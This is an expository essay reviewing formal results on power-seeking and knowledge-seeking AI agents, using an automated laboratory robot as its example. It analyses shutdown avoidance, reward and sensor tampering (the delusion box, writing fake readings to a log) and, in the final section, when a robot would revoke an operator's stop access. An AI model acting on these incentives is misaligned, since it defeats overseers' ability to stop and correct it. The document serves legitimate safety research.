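This is how well the agent could do from $s$, averaged over reward functions drawn from a distribution $\mathcal D$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't control which state it is already in, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a terminal state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

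Turner and colleagues define "most" reward functions using orbits. A reward function's orbit is the set of all reward functions produced by shuffling its values among the states. A comparison holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members satisfy it as satisfy its reverse.

One of Turner and colleagues' results holds for any discount rate. If the futures open to the agent after one action include a relabelled copy of those open after another, then under some further conditions the first action is optimal for at least as many members of each orbit. Exact copies are rare, so they also proved results for agents that maximize average reward per step over an endless run, for which only where the agent ends up matters. Suppose a robot can end up switched off or parked permanently at any of three benches, and each of these four states has a different reward. There are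 24 ways to assign the four rewards. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six, and in the other 18 the robot does better to avoid it. Turner and colleagues use a general version of this count to conclude that average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown.

Even within this theory, seeking power is not always the best move for most goals. In one example, an agent can go to a position with a POWER of 3/4 or to one with a POWER of 2/3. The first gives access to three end states, including both of those available from the second, but it reaches those two by a longer route. When the rewards are random, the position with less POWER is the better choice two times in three. A robot that spends a turn requesting more turns faces a similar trade-off.

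### A known objective and the vote

Turner and colleagues note that their results apply to individual reward functions as well as to distributions over them. For an objective that an engineer wrote down, this means only that at least as many of its shuffled versions favour keeping options open as oppose it. The results do not determine which group the original objective belongs to.

Information gain is also the wrong kind of function for these theorems, because it depends on what the agent already believes. If a robot with a perfect reader tests the same four compounds twice, the laboratory may be in the same physical state both times, but the first reading yields one bit and the second yields none. Counting the robot's records as part of the state fixes this. For the robot with eight candidate compounds, the records are a list of the compounds not yet ruled out, and there are 255 possible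 lists. Information gain gives 3 bits to each of the eight lists with a single compound, 2 bits to each of the 28 pairs, and so on down to zero for the full list. Shuffling those values among the lists produces a huge number of other goals, including one that gives its top score when the robot cannot decide between compounds two, five and seven. Exactly one arrangement is information gain, and once an engineer knows that the program uses it, the behavior that the other arrangements would reward does not matter.

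Counting which option most goals favour can mislead in both directions about information gain. Suppose a robot must choose between a storeroom, where it can leave the shelves in any of ten arrangements, and an instrument that will settle its question. Across all the ways of assigning eleven different rewards to the eleven outcomes, the highest falls in the storeroom ten times out of eleven. Most goals therefore favour the storeroom, but information gain favours the instrument. Suppose instead that the question is already settled, and the robot can switch off or go on to any of the ten arrangements. Ten out of eleven assignments favour going on, but information gain is zero either way, so even a tiny penalty for running would make switching off the better choice.

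The theorem about shutdown implies even less when the reward is information gain, because it concerns average reward over an endless run. Whether the total information gained levels off or grows as a logarithm of time or a power of time with an exponent below one, the long-run average per step is zero whatever the robot does. Shutdown therefore scores the same as every other plan, unless the robot has an endless supply of new questions. Otherwise, any incentive to keep running must come from an objective that adds up gains over a finite horizon or discounts later ones.

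Turner and colleagues also assume that the agent always sees the full state of its environment, but an experimenter is useful because some of that state is hidden. They expect their main conclusions to generalize and leave partial observability to future work. They do mention one case close to an experimenter, an agent that plays Atari video games and optimizes for curiosity. Avoiding the character's death helps both this agent and one that is trying to finish the game. The character has to be alive to reach parts of the game the curious agent has not yet seen, so no theorem about most goals is needed to explain why survival helps it.

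### Systems that people can redirect

Real systems are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced optimality with a weaker property. They consider any procedure with an adjustable setting $\theta$, such as a reward function, and write $p(B \mid \theta)$ for the probability that it brings about an outcome in the set $B$. The procedure is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ in $n$ ways if every setting that favours $A$ can be rearranged into $n$ settings that favour $B$, with no two rearrangements producing the same setting. Their theorem is then that, in every orbit,

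$$\#\{\theta : p(B\mid\theta) > p(A\mid\theta)\} \;\ge\; n \cdot \#\{\theta : p(A\mid\theta) > p(B\mid\theta)\}.$$

The simplest example of the power-seeking theorems comes from the video game Pac-Man. The character can die at once or survive to eat either a cherry or an apple, and the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Of the six possible orders, two make death best and four make a fruit best. A procedure that picks an outcome at random also counts as retargetable, but one that chooses death whatever the order does not.

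Which move most shuffles favour depends on what the rewards are shuffled among. Turner and Tadepalli describe the opening of another game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the character has five possible moves. Suppose it dies unless it climbs down the ladder. If the rewards are shuffled among the moves, four-fifths of the shuffles favour one of the four fatal moves. If they are shuffled among the later outcomes, most shuffles favour the ladder, because a living character can reach many more outcomes.

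The theorem is more useful for an automated scientist if the shuffled settings are research questions. Suppose a robot has time to measure one of four reaction constants, and its engineers put a positive weight on the bits it gains about each. It can measure the first constant at its own bench, but to measure any of the others it must first request an instrument, which the laboratory always grants. Assume that the request uses no measuring time and that all four measurements yield equally many bits. If a set of weights favours the first constant, swapping that constant's weight with any of the other three produces an arrangement that favours a different constant. A lookahead planner therefore makes a request in at least three-quarters of the arrangements, leaving aside ties. That figure could help someone who had to approve the robot before its users had chosen their questions, but once the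 weights are set, it is easier to inspect them directly.

One-step selection never makes a request, so it measures the first constant whatever the weights are. It is therefore not retargetable, and the theorem does not apply to it. Turner and Tadepalli make a related point about DQN, an early deep-learning method used to play games. DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge* under any of the rewards they considered, so changing the reward cannot redirect it to other rooms. They speculate that better algorithms will be easier to redirect and therefore more inclined to seek power.

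### Systems that learn their goals

A network trained on information gain may end up pursuing something else. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, begin with a video game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin, which is always at the end of the level during training. Reaching the coin and reaching the end therefore fit the training equally well as goals. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Krakovna and Kramar define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions that fit the trained behaviour, and they assume that training picks one of them at random.

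Suppose the agent then faces a situation it never met in training, where it can shut down or carry on, and that carrying on would let it reach $n$ different states to which it can keep returning. For any goal under which shutdown is best, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of these states gives a new goal under which the agent should carry on, because it visits the shutdown state once but can collect the other reward repeatedly. The new goal is still compatible with the training results, because the agent never visited either state in training. There are $n$ such swaps, so at least $n/(n+1)$ of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90% when there are nine such states.

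A state counts towards $n$ only if the discount rate $\gamma$ is high enough that the expected discounted number of visits exceeds one. If the state is ten steps away and the agent can then stay there, $\gamma$ has to be above roughly 0.825.

The proof depends on a reward that can be collected repeatedly, which information gain does not provide. Repeating a test yields no information if the reader is perfect, and less each time if it is faulty. The proof therefore does not cover a system that has learned to pursue information gain. The theorem better fits a system whose training went wrong, so that it learned to pursue something correlated with information gain, such as strong colour changes in the assay, because it could collect that reward indefinitely.

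It also assumes that the agent can't return to any state it visited in training. A laboratory robot that avoids shutdown would usually go back to running assays like the ones it trained on. The training results then constrain its rewards for continuing, so the swaps may no longer be allowed. Krakovna and Kramar list this and the random choice of goal among the assumptions they would like others to relax.

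### A larger laboratory can imitate a smaller one

An engineer who knows the objective can compare two laboratories directly. Suppose the larger one has everything the smaller one has, plus extra instruments, time or staff that the robot is free to leave idle. Any plan that works in the smaller laboratory also works in the larger one, with the same probabilities for the results and the same expected score. If $\Pi(L)$ is the set of plans available in laboratory $L$ and $G$ is the score, then

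$$\Pi(L) \subseteq \Pi(L') \;\Rightarrow\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi(L')} \mathbb{E}[G(\pi)] \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi(L)} \mathbb{E}[G(\pi)].$$

This argument holds whatever $G$ measures, including bits and discoveries. $V(b)$ never falls as the budget grows, and the argument extends this observation to instruments, capacity and freedom from interruption, since a robot that can keep running can also sit idle.

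The larger laboratory is strictly better when every best plan in it uses something the smaller one lacks. Under information gain, an extra test adds value if the best shorter plan might end with two hypotheses still possible and a test available that would help tell them apart. An extra turn can add value even without such a test, if it leaves time to clean a reader whose readings would otherwise be worthless.

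The argument fails if the larger laboratory can't reproduce the conditions of the smaller one. A second bench may incur rent even if the robot doesn't use it. A high-throughput machine may run only full plates, so the robot can't test one sample at a time. The laboratory's owners may watch a large operation more closely and stop it sooner.

Extra options can also leave a planner worse off if it uses them poorly. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely and a sample is large enough for three tests, each with a 10% error rate, which together yield 0.862 bits. A new instrument yields 0.6 bits but destroys the whole sample. A planner that looks only one step ahead compares 0.6 bits with the 0.531 from one ordinary test, chooses the instrument, and finishes with 0.6 bits instead of 0.862. Planning further ahead would avoid this loss, because the planner would ignore the instrument and run the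 three tests.

### The same argument with unknown goals

Tarsney also starts from one set of options containing another, but he considers agents whose goals are unknown. His agents face a finite decision tree of choices and chance events. Each strategy produces a lottery, which is a probability distribution over final outcomes, and an agent has more power when it can choose from a larger set of lotteries. He draws the agent's utility function at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no utility function in advance, and almost never makes all outcomes equally good. He compares four ways one set of lotteries can be larger than another.

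| Relation | The more powerful position has | Random agent's choice between the two |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other has, and more | More likely the powerful one |
| Interiority | Lotteries that extend beyond the other's in every direction | The powerful one, with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | A copy of the other's lotteries with the outcomes relabelled, and more | At least as likely the powerful one |
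| Permuted interiority | Lotteries that extend beyond such a copy in every direction | More likely the powerful one |

One laboratory's set of options contains the other's. No utility function makes the larger set worse, but some make the two sets equally good. Assuming that agents break ties at random, the random agent is therefore only "more likely" to choose the larger set, not certain to.

Interiority, which requires the set of available lotteries to extend in every direction, yields the strongest result. Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power might provide it, with some idealization, but they can't provide it for lotteries over an experimenter's own final beliefs. The rules of probability require an agent's belief before a test to equal the average of its possible beliefs after it. A robot that gives compound three a 1/8 chance of being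 the blocker can't plan an experiment that it expects to leave it certain of compound three. Some lotteries over beliefs therefore stay out of reach no matter how large the laboratory is. For a system scored on its beliefs, more resources never hurt and often help, but the guarantee that they always help doesn't apply.

### Good's theorem on free information

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1966 that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximizes expected utility. If $a$ ranges over the agent's possible actions, $u(a)$ is the utility of taking action $a$, and $y$ is the result of a free test, then

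$$\mathbb{E}_y\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[u(a) \mid y\big]\Big] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[u(a)\big].$$

Tarsney connects this to his inclusion relation. An agent that receives the result can ignore it and act as it would have without it, so it keeps every lottery it had before. Similarly, a larger laboratory can leave its extra equipment off, so it keeps every option a smaller one has.

Suppose a chemist must choose one of two compounds to develop and is 95% sure that the first is better. A test that errs one time in ten is worth nothing to the chemist, even if it is free, because a result favoring the second compound would still leave the chemist 68% sure of the first and so wouldn't change the choice. But the test has an expected information gain of 0.115 bits, so a robot scored on information gain should run it if it is free.

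The expected-gain formula can also be read as a special case of Good's theorem. In this case, a forecaster assigns a probability to every hypothesis and is scored by the base-2 logarithm of the probability assigned to the true one. Reporting their actual beliefs maximizes the forecaster's expected score, which is then minus the entropy of those beliefs. A free test therefore raises the expected score by exactly the expected information gain. In this problem, any result that shifts the forecaster's beliefs also changes the best report, so every informative test is useful.

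### Objections to the theorems

This argument may seem too easy to be worth making. The philosopher Gallow (2024), whom Tarsney quotes, objects that some definitions of power make it a tautology that power is useful. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without sacrifice, more of it is better by definition, and the claim is uninteresting. Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent, but he does not count power-seeking among them.

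Tarsney grants that his first two results are elementary but defends them on two grounds. First, an agent will give something up or take some risk to reach a strictly more valuable position. For example, it will leave a safe but weaker position to gamble on a stronger one if the chance of a bad outcome is small enough. Second, the results bring together several goals that others had proposed separately, including survival, information and resources. He concedes that real choices nearly always involve trade-offs, so pure inclusion is rare.

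Gallow's objection also has some force against the imitation argument, which shows that extra capacity is worth having if the system gives up nothing for it. That point is not in serious dispute. An engineer needs to know how much the system would give up for the capacity, and that depends on the slope of $V(b)$, not on the definition of power. The calculation that favours a request with a 70% chance of success is not a tautology, because the planner risks one of its two remaining slots on it.

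*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. Tarsney, who adds limits of his own, takes Thorstad to conclude that the theorems do not strongly support fears of catastrophe. Most of the earlier theorems assume that the agent maximizes a discounted sum of separate rewards, one for each time step. Information gain does not meet that condition unless the robot's records count as part of the state, because the gain from a test depends on earlier tests.

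*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that others conflate. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that they would do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad gives the example that money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

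The imitation argument establishes Goal Realization for an experimenter. Goal Pursuit is easier to establish for a formula than for a person, because an objective that contains only bits has no other value to limit the pursuit of information. Thorstad allows that goals could be badly mis-specified if programmers had to write them as simple formulas, and an information score is such a formula. But he doubts that advanced systems will receive their goals this way. To support this, he uses the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run trials. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused on moral grounds. The refusal is evidence that the model can recognize the problem when a user describes it, but much weaker evidence about what an agent would do in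 the middle of a project when nobody has pointed the problem out.

His third claim does not follow when the objective is information gain on an ordinary laboratory question. An action that changes the budget can be worth at most the number of bits still to be gained, which is never more than 3 for the robot with eight candidate compounds. With a noisy instrument, an agent whose objective included no costs would accept even a tiny improvement, but it would still need an action that achieved the improvement and a way to foresee that effect.

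### Comparing laboratories when neither contains the other

Most real choices are between resources of different kinds. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power could predict, for every such choice, which option an agent with unknown goals is more likely to take.

His proof compares two kinds of control over a set of outcomes. With four outcomes, the first option lets the agent eliminate one, leaving the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. The second lets it raise one outcome's chance to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An easy-to-please agent gives one outcome a utility of 0 and the rest 1. It expects 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second, so it takes the first. A hard-to-please agent gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0. It expects 1/3 from the first option and 1/2 from the second, so it takes the second. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's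 goals can't say which choice is more likely, because that depends on how common each type of agent is.

Knowing the goal removes this limit, at least for an ideal planner. In Tarsney's set-up, an agent with a given utility function values each position by the highest expected utility it can get from there, so it can compare any two positions, though some may tie. Suppose a robot with two equally likely hypotheses can have either three tests with a 10% error rate or one test with a 1% error rate. The three tests yield 0.862 bits and the single test 0.919, so a robot maximising information gain would choose the single test. If it were offered four of the weaker tests instead of three, it would choose those, because they yield 0.922 bits. A system scored on active compounds found might still choose the three weaker tests over the better one, because it could use them on three different compounds.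 Which laboratory is more powerful therefore depends on the system's goal, but an engineer who knows the goal can predict the system's choice.

The engineer also needs to know what each position leads to. For a second instrument, that means knowing how likely the laboratory is to approve it, how long it will take to arrive, and whether the robot's model includes approval and delivery. The calculation may be too large to carry out exactly. If a neural network makes the choices, the formula used in training may not describe the goal it learned. Krakovna and Kramar tried to quantify this uncertainty.

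Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. It may be of little use for predicting the behavior of agents that face many competitors, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. Present-day laboratory robots are in the second situation, surrounded by schedulers, purchasing rules and other users. If a robot has a written objective, an engineer can include those obstacles in the calculation as costs and probabilities. If a language agent's goal is a sentence typed by a user, the engineer knows more about the goal than if it were a random utility function, but has no formula for it. Tarsney's result implies that predicting the agent's behavior may then depend on knowing in detail how such agents get their goals.

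## Whether a knowledge-seeker wants control of its inputs and its own off switch

A knowledge-seeking agent is a theoretical agent whose utility depends only on what it learns about its environment. Computer scientists have studied how such an agent would behave with unlimited computing power, including whether it would tamper with its own sensors or try to keep itself running. The agent resembles an automated scientist with no assigned question, so it may investigate anything, including its own hardware and the people who run it.

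The idea of a knowledge-seeking agent grew out of AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed as a model of general intelligence. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives simpler programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed an agent that needs no teacher to supply rewards and aims only to explore its whole world optimally. Orseau (2014), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents*, added that an agent that depends on a teacher to define its tasks isn't fully autonomous. *AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis with accompanying software, gives another motive, which is that rewards are arbitrary, whereas knowledge is an objective quantity once somebody has chosen the hypotheses and their prior probabilities.

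### Surprise and information

Let $h$ be the agent's history of actions and observations, and let $w_\nu$ be the prior probability it gives to environment $\nu$. Its overall prediction is a weighted average over environments, $\xi(h)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(h)$. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, write the main versions of the agent in one notation:

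$$u_{\text{Square}} = -\xi(h), \qquad u_{\text{Shannon}} = -\log \xi(h), \qquad u_{\text{KL}} = H(w_{\text{before}}) - H(w_{\text{after}}).$$

The Square and Shannon agents, which Orseau introduced in 2011, score highly when they observe something they had considered improbable. Theorists call them entropy-seeking. The KL agent's score is the information gain an ordinary experimenter uses, but its hypotheses cover the whole environment.

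In a world without chance, an observation can surprise the agent only because the agent didn't know which world it was in. Seeking surprise then leads to learning. In a noisy world, the unpredictability of an observation $y$ has two sources:

$$H(y) = I(\theta; y) + H(y \mid \theta).$$

The first term is the expected information gain about the hypotheses $\theta$, and the second is the noise that would remain even if the agent knew the truth. In the two-hypothesis example, the first test yields 0.531 bits of information gain and 0.469 bits of noise. An entropy-seeking agent is rewarded for both, so it may score higher by finding a richer source of noise. A screen that flashes one of 16 colours at random gives 4 bits of surprise per look, more than any yes-or-no test can, however many times the agent looks.

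In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau acknowledged that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments and that in a stochastic one it might stare at a detuned television forever. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter introduced the KL agent to fix this in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (2013). They showed that it does not treat noise as information and that it learns to predict the results even of actions it does not take.

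Aslanides and colleagues tested approximate versions of all three agents in a simulated maze of 100 tiles. An agent could see only whether the neighbouring tiles were walls, and one tile gave a reward at random 75% of the time. In one set of runs, the agents knew the layout but not where the reward tile was. Once the Square and Shannon agents found it, they stayed there, because its random rewards were the only unpredictable thing left. The KL agent had nothing more to learn and wandered at random.

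In another set, the agents began uncertain about every tile, and the KL agent explored considerably more than the others. In one illustrated run, it found the reward tile early, ignored the rewards, and had discovered more than 90% of the maze by step 440. It also kept gaining information from tiles it had already visited, because it was still estimating how likely each was to give a reward. The value of more time to the KL agent therefore depended on the hypotheses its programmers had given it. Every further step had some value with the wide set, but none with the narrow set once the agent had found the reward tile.

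### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what four ideal agents would do if they could rewrite their own observations. They put a "delusion box" between the world and the agent. At each step, the agent sends an action to the world and a program to the box. The box runs the program on whatever the world returns, and the agent sees only the output. The initial program leaves observations unchanged. In a real machine, the equivalent might be access to the hardware that delivers its reward.

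The reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of each observation, so it programs the box to report the maximum reward, 1, at every step. The agent will use the box by the time $P$, the probability it assigns to such a box existing, exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward it expects without using the box. If $\bar r$ is 0.5, that threshold is two-thirds.

The goal-seeking agent treats its goal as achieved when its observations match a certain pattern, and each step of delay halves the value of achieving it. If the agent needs five steps to produce the pattern without the box and two to fake it with the box, it uses the box once $P$ exceeds 1/8. The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it predicts its next observation correctly, so it programs the box to produce a predictable stream and no longer observes the world.

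The knowledge-seeking agent scores by ruling out possible environments. Suppose it begins with 16 equally likely ones: eight possible worlds, each with and without a box. If it programs the box and sees its own program's output, it can rule out the eight environments that have no box. It learns nothing from further use, because the box hides whatever would tell the remaining eight apart. It has to look at the real world to rule out seven more.

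This is the reasoning behind Ring and Orseau's Statement 4, that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent "will not consistently use the delusion box". The wording allows occasional use, which is worth one bit in this example. Their argument covers an agent that already knows its true environment and chooses actions accordingly. They expect an agent that is still learning to behave similarly.

Orseau said in the interview that, intuitively, an agent cannot add new knowledge to its environment because it already knows what it would add. The formula for expected information gain leads to the same conclusion. If a robot writes "enzyme stopped" into its own sensor feed, that reading has probability 1 under every hypothesis about the compounds, so the expected gain is $\log_2(1/1) = 0$.

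But the protection depends on how the system computes its score. An ideal knowledge-seeker calculates information gain from its own beliefs, using a model that includes tampering among its possible actions. An engineer might instead have a separate program read the laboratory's log file, update the probabilities and report the fall in entropy to the robot as a reward. If the robot could write to that file, it could get a reward of 3 bits without doing any chemistry by inventing a few readings that pointed to compound five. A system trained to maximize that reward is in the same position as Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent, even though the reward was designed to measure information gain.

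A robot that has identified the blocker among eight compounds could also erase its records, run the three tests again and gain the same 3 bits. This earns it nothing if the score subtracts the 3 bits lost in the erasure, but if the score adds up only the gains that follow each result, the robot can repeat the cycle for as long as it has reagents. A knowledge-seeker therefore has no reason to fake its inputs only if its score accurately reflects what it believes before and after every change, including changes to its memory.

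### Survival as a means of learning

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. For comparison, they defined a survival agent, whose only utility is to keep its original code. This agent avoids anything it believes might alter its program, and in some environments it eventually stops exploring. In one example, the environment deletes the agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. After enough experience, the survival agent never tries that action again, so it won't find out if the environment has changed.

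In "Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents", Ring and Orseau argue that the reinforcement-learning agent becomes equivalent to a survival agent once it has a delusion box. The box gives it the maximum reward at every step, so it can lose reward only if its code changes. They argue this for a special case in which the agent's program can change only into a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output zero. They suggest that the conclusion holds more widely.

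Ring and Orseau argue in Statement 7 that the knowledge-seeking agent does not reduce to a survival agent. Their argument uses a simpler agent that scores a point whenever an observation differs from its prediction. They assume that an agent whose code has changed receives only predictable observations, so the simpler agent needs intact code to score, but intact code does not guarantee a surprise. A knowledge-seeker therefore has reason to risk its survival when it would learn too little by staying safe.

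They still write that the agent "tries to survive", and that the threat of death makes it "somewhat more timorous". It has an instrumental reason to survive, because it needs its code to keep choosing informative actions. In their equations, the agent's original utility function still scores the history after new code replaces the old, so the agent loses only the difference between what it would have learned and what the new code learns. If the new code chose experiments equally well, the agent would have no reason to resist the change.

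Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter show that the KL agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, which supports the same conclusion because permanent shutdown is such a trap. Orseau noted that if knowledge were defined as the ability to predict the future, an agent built to seek it might jump into a trap, where every observation is the same and prediction is perfect. The knowledge-seeking agent gives this no value because it can learn nothing more in a trap.

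Learning can also require an agent to take risks that a survival agent would avoid. In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) studied agents guaranteed to eventually approach the best possible performance in any computable environment. They proved that, under an assumption about the true environment, such an agent will be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. The guarantee requires the agent to keep trying actions it believes are bad, in case it is wrong, and some of these may be fatal.

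An information-seeker with a finite horizon would delay an action that might destroy it until it had less future information to lose. If opening a sealed vessel might wreck a robot, the robot should normally run its other useful tests first. At the last step of its horizon, survival has no further value, so opening the vessel is as good as any other test with the same expected information gain, provided the result reaches its records. Ring and Orseau's agent never reaches a last step, because its horizon always lies a fixed number of steps ahead.

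Ring and Orseau support their claims with arguments and give proofs only where they can. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best choice for an artificial general intelligence because it alone behaves in accordance with its design. That claim concerns self-deception, but an agent that investigates exactly what its designers told it to may still harm people, because its utility function contains no term for them. Ring and Orseau mention hiding, negotiating and eliminating threats as ways for the goal-seeking agent to reach safety, and the knowledge-seeker's utility function doesn't rule these out either.

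### Control over equipment, readings and people

An automated scientist can gain information by controlling its equipment. Steadier instruments reduce the noise in each reading, and control over conditions lets it separate causes that normally occur together. For example, an enzyme might fail every afternoon, when the laboratory is both warm and dusty. If heat and dust are equally likely to be the cause, another month of watching yields zero bits about which one is responsible, because both hypotheses predict the same readings. With a thermostat, the scientist can warm the enzyme in clean air, and one accurate test yields the one bit needed to identify the cause.

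Control can also destroy information. If the question is how often a reaction starts by itself, a robot that triggers the reaction every time learns nothing. In the extreme case, a robot that chooses its own sensor readings learns nothing about the world from them. An information objective therefore gives a robot no general reason to want as much control as possible. It gives the robot a reason to control whatever would otherwise obscure the answer, but not the outcome it is trying to measure.

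How much a knowledge-seeking agent gains from controlling people depends on what it is studying. A robot studying an enzyme learns nothing about the chemistry from its operator's decisions. Influence over the operator is therefore worth only the tests it adds or saves, and it is worth nothing if the operator cannot change the budget or stop the run. An agent that studies the whole world would also study people. It would learn little from watching them carry out its own orders, which gives it some reason to leave them alone. It would have as much reason to experiment on them whenever it expected to gain more information that way, and its score subtracts nothing for distress or injury.

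### Whether curiosity leads to empowerment

Some researchers build agents that pursue control for its own sake. The usual measure is empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, give the original definition. For a sequence of $n$ actions $A_{1:n}$ and the observation $O_n$ that follows, empowerment is

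$$\mathfrak{E}^n = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_{1:n};\,O_n).$$

Empowerment is the largest amount of information the agent could send to its own later sensors through its actions. Abel and colleagues give the example of a car, which has more empowerment with a full tank than with an empty one because it can bring about more outcomes.

Empowerment is a maximum over the ways an agent could choose its actions, so it counts distinct outcomes instead of actions. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent picked actions uniformly at random, they would carry only about 0.08 bits of information about the outcome. Its empowerment is one bit, because it could choose the last action half the time.

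According to *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015), an agent that maximizes empowerment moves towards states from which it can reach the most future states within its planning horizon. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the objective favors actions with predictable outcomes, so the agent may stay in a small area where it can switch among many states. A curious agent would eventually leave such an area because it would have nothing left to learn there.

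*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) claims that curiosity and empowerment lead to the same behavior. It argues that an agent trying to reduce its uncertainty and keep its options open will gather power as a direct result, even when power doesn't immediately increase its reward. The paper applies this argument to an AI scientist that pursues truth "purely out of intellectual curiosity". If this is right, an automated scientist would have a reason to seek control even when control wouldn't help its experiments.

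The robot with eight candidate compounds shows that information gain and empowerment can favor opposite actions. If it mixes none of the compounds with the enzyme, the enzyme certainly keeps working. If it mixes in all eight, the enzyme certainly stops. By choosing between these two tests the robot controls the color completely, which is 1 bit of empowerment over the reading, and learns nothing. If it mixes in four, it expects to learn a full bit, and it has no control over the color, which is equally likely to change or not whichever four it picks. For any reading $y$ that follows an action $a$,

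$$H(y) = I(a;y) + I(\theta;y\mid a) + H(y\mid a,\theta).$$

The three terms measure how much of the reading the action, the unknown, and noise each determine. A yes-or-no reading carries at most 1 bit in total, so the more of it the action determines, the less the agent can learn from it about the unknown.

Abel and colleagues define an agent's plasticity as how much its observations influence its later actions. In a related result about whole histories of interaction, they prove that the information exchanged between an agent and its environment divides into plasticity and empowerment, and that the two can be in tension. Plasticity differs from information gain because it concerns actions rather than beliefs. An automated scientist still needs plasticity, since its results have to affect what it does next.

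Hayashi and Takahashi's derivation does not show that a curious agent will seek control. They start from Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that learns by predicting its own actions, and define a quantity called variational empowerment. In their equations, this equals true empowerment minus a penalty for the distance between the agent's current mixture of policies and the optimal policy. The penalty shrinks to zero as the agent learns, and they describe this as maximizing empowerment. But the agent has only maximized an estimate that can't exceed the true value. An agent that learns to estimate correctly that it has one bit of control still has only one bit, and nothing in the derivation implies that it would move somewhere with more.

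In an appendix, they add that when the optimal policy is deterministic, the penalty may be the same for every action, in which case it doesn't change what the agent chooses. Their paper reports no experiments, and they describe the results as mainly conceptual and based on assumptions that include unlimited computation and memory.

They also give the example of an agent that can enter either a region with many possible actions and partial knowledge or one with fewer actions and less information, for the same short-term reward. An empowerment-seeker prefers the first region. Because control and information vary together here, the example can't show which of them attracts a curious agent. A different choice would separate them, between a bench with 16 settings whose effects a robot knows perfectly and a sealed instrument with one button that reveals the answer to a yes-or-no question. A robot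 scored on information gain presses the button, because the instrument offers up to 1 bit of information and no empowerment, while the bench offers 4 bits of empowerment and no information.

*Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) lists several kinds of unknown that an agent might explore, including the dynamics of its environment. When the unknown is the effect of the agent's own actions, curiosity and empowerment can coincide until the agent learns what its controls do, since it has to try them to find out. Hayashi and Takahashi's warning about an AI scientist may therefore be correct, but for the instrumental reason they hoped to go beyond. Control over a laboratory helps the scientist run better experiments, and the incentive to seek that control lasts only while there are experiments worth running.

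### A stop that may come after the first test

An off switch matters to a knowledge-seeker because it can prevent further tests. Suppose a robot is deciding between two equally likely hypotheses, using a test with a 10% error rate, and has three slots in which to act. With probability $q$, an operator will stop the run after the first slot. The robot can use that slot to run a test or to make the stop impossible, for example by revoking the operator's access.

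One, two and three tests yield 0.531, 0.742 and 0.862 bits. If the robot tests first, it expects

$$(1-q)\times 0.862 + q \times 0.531 = 0.862 - 0.331\,q.$$

If the robot prevents the stop first, it has two slots left and expects to gain 0.742 bits. Prevention yields more expected information when $q$, the chance that the operator stops the run at this point, exceeds $0.120/0.331$, or about 0.36. The robot therefore has a reason to interfere if the operator stops half of all runs at this point, but not if the operator stops one in ten.

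The threshold falls as the run gets longer, to 0.15 with four slots and 0.08 with five. This is because diminishing returns make the slot that the robot gives up less informative, while the stop would take away more tests. With only two slots, prevention never beats testing, because it uses up the slot it would save. A short run therefore weakens this incentive much more than a question with quickly diminishing returns does.

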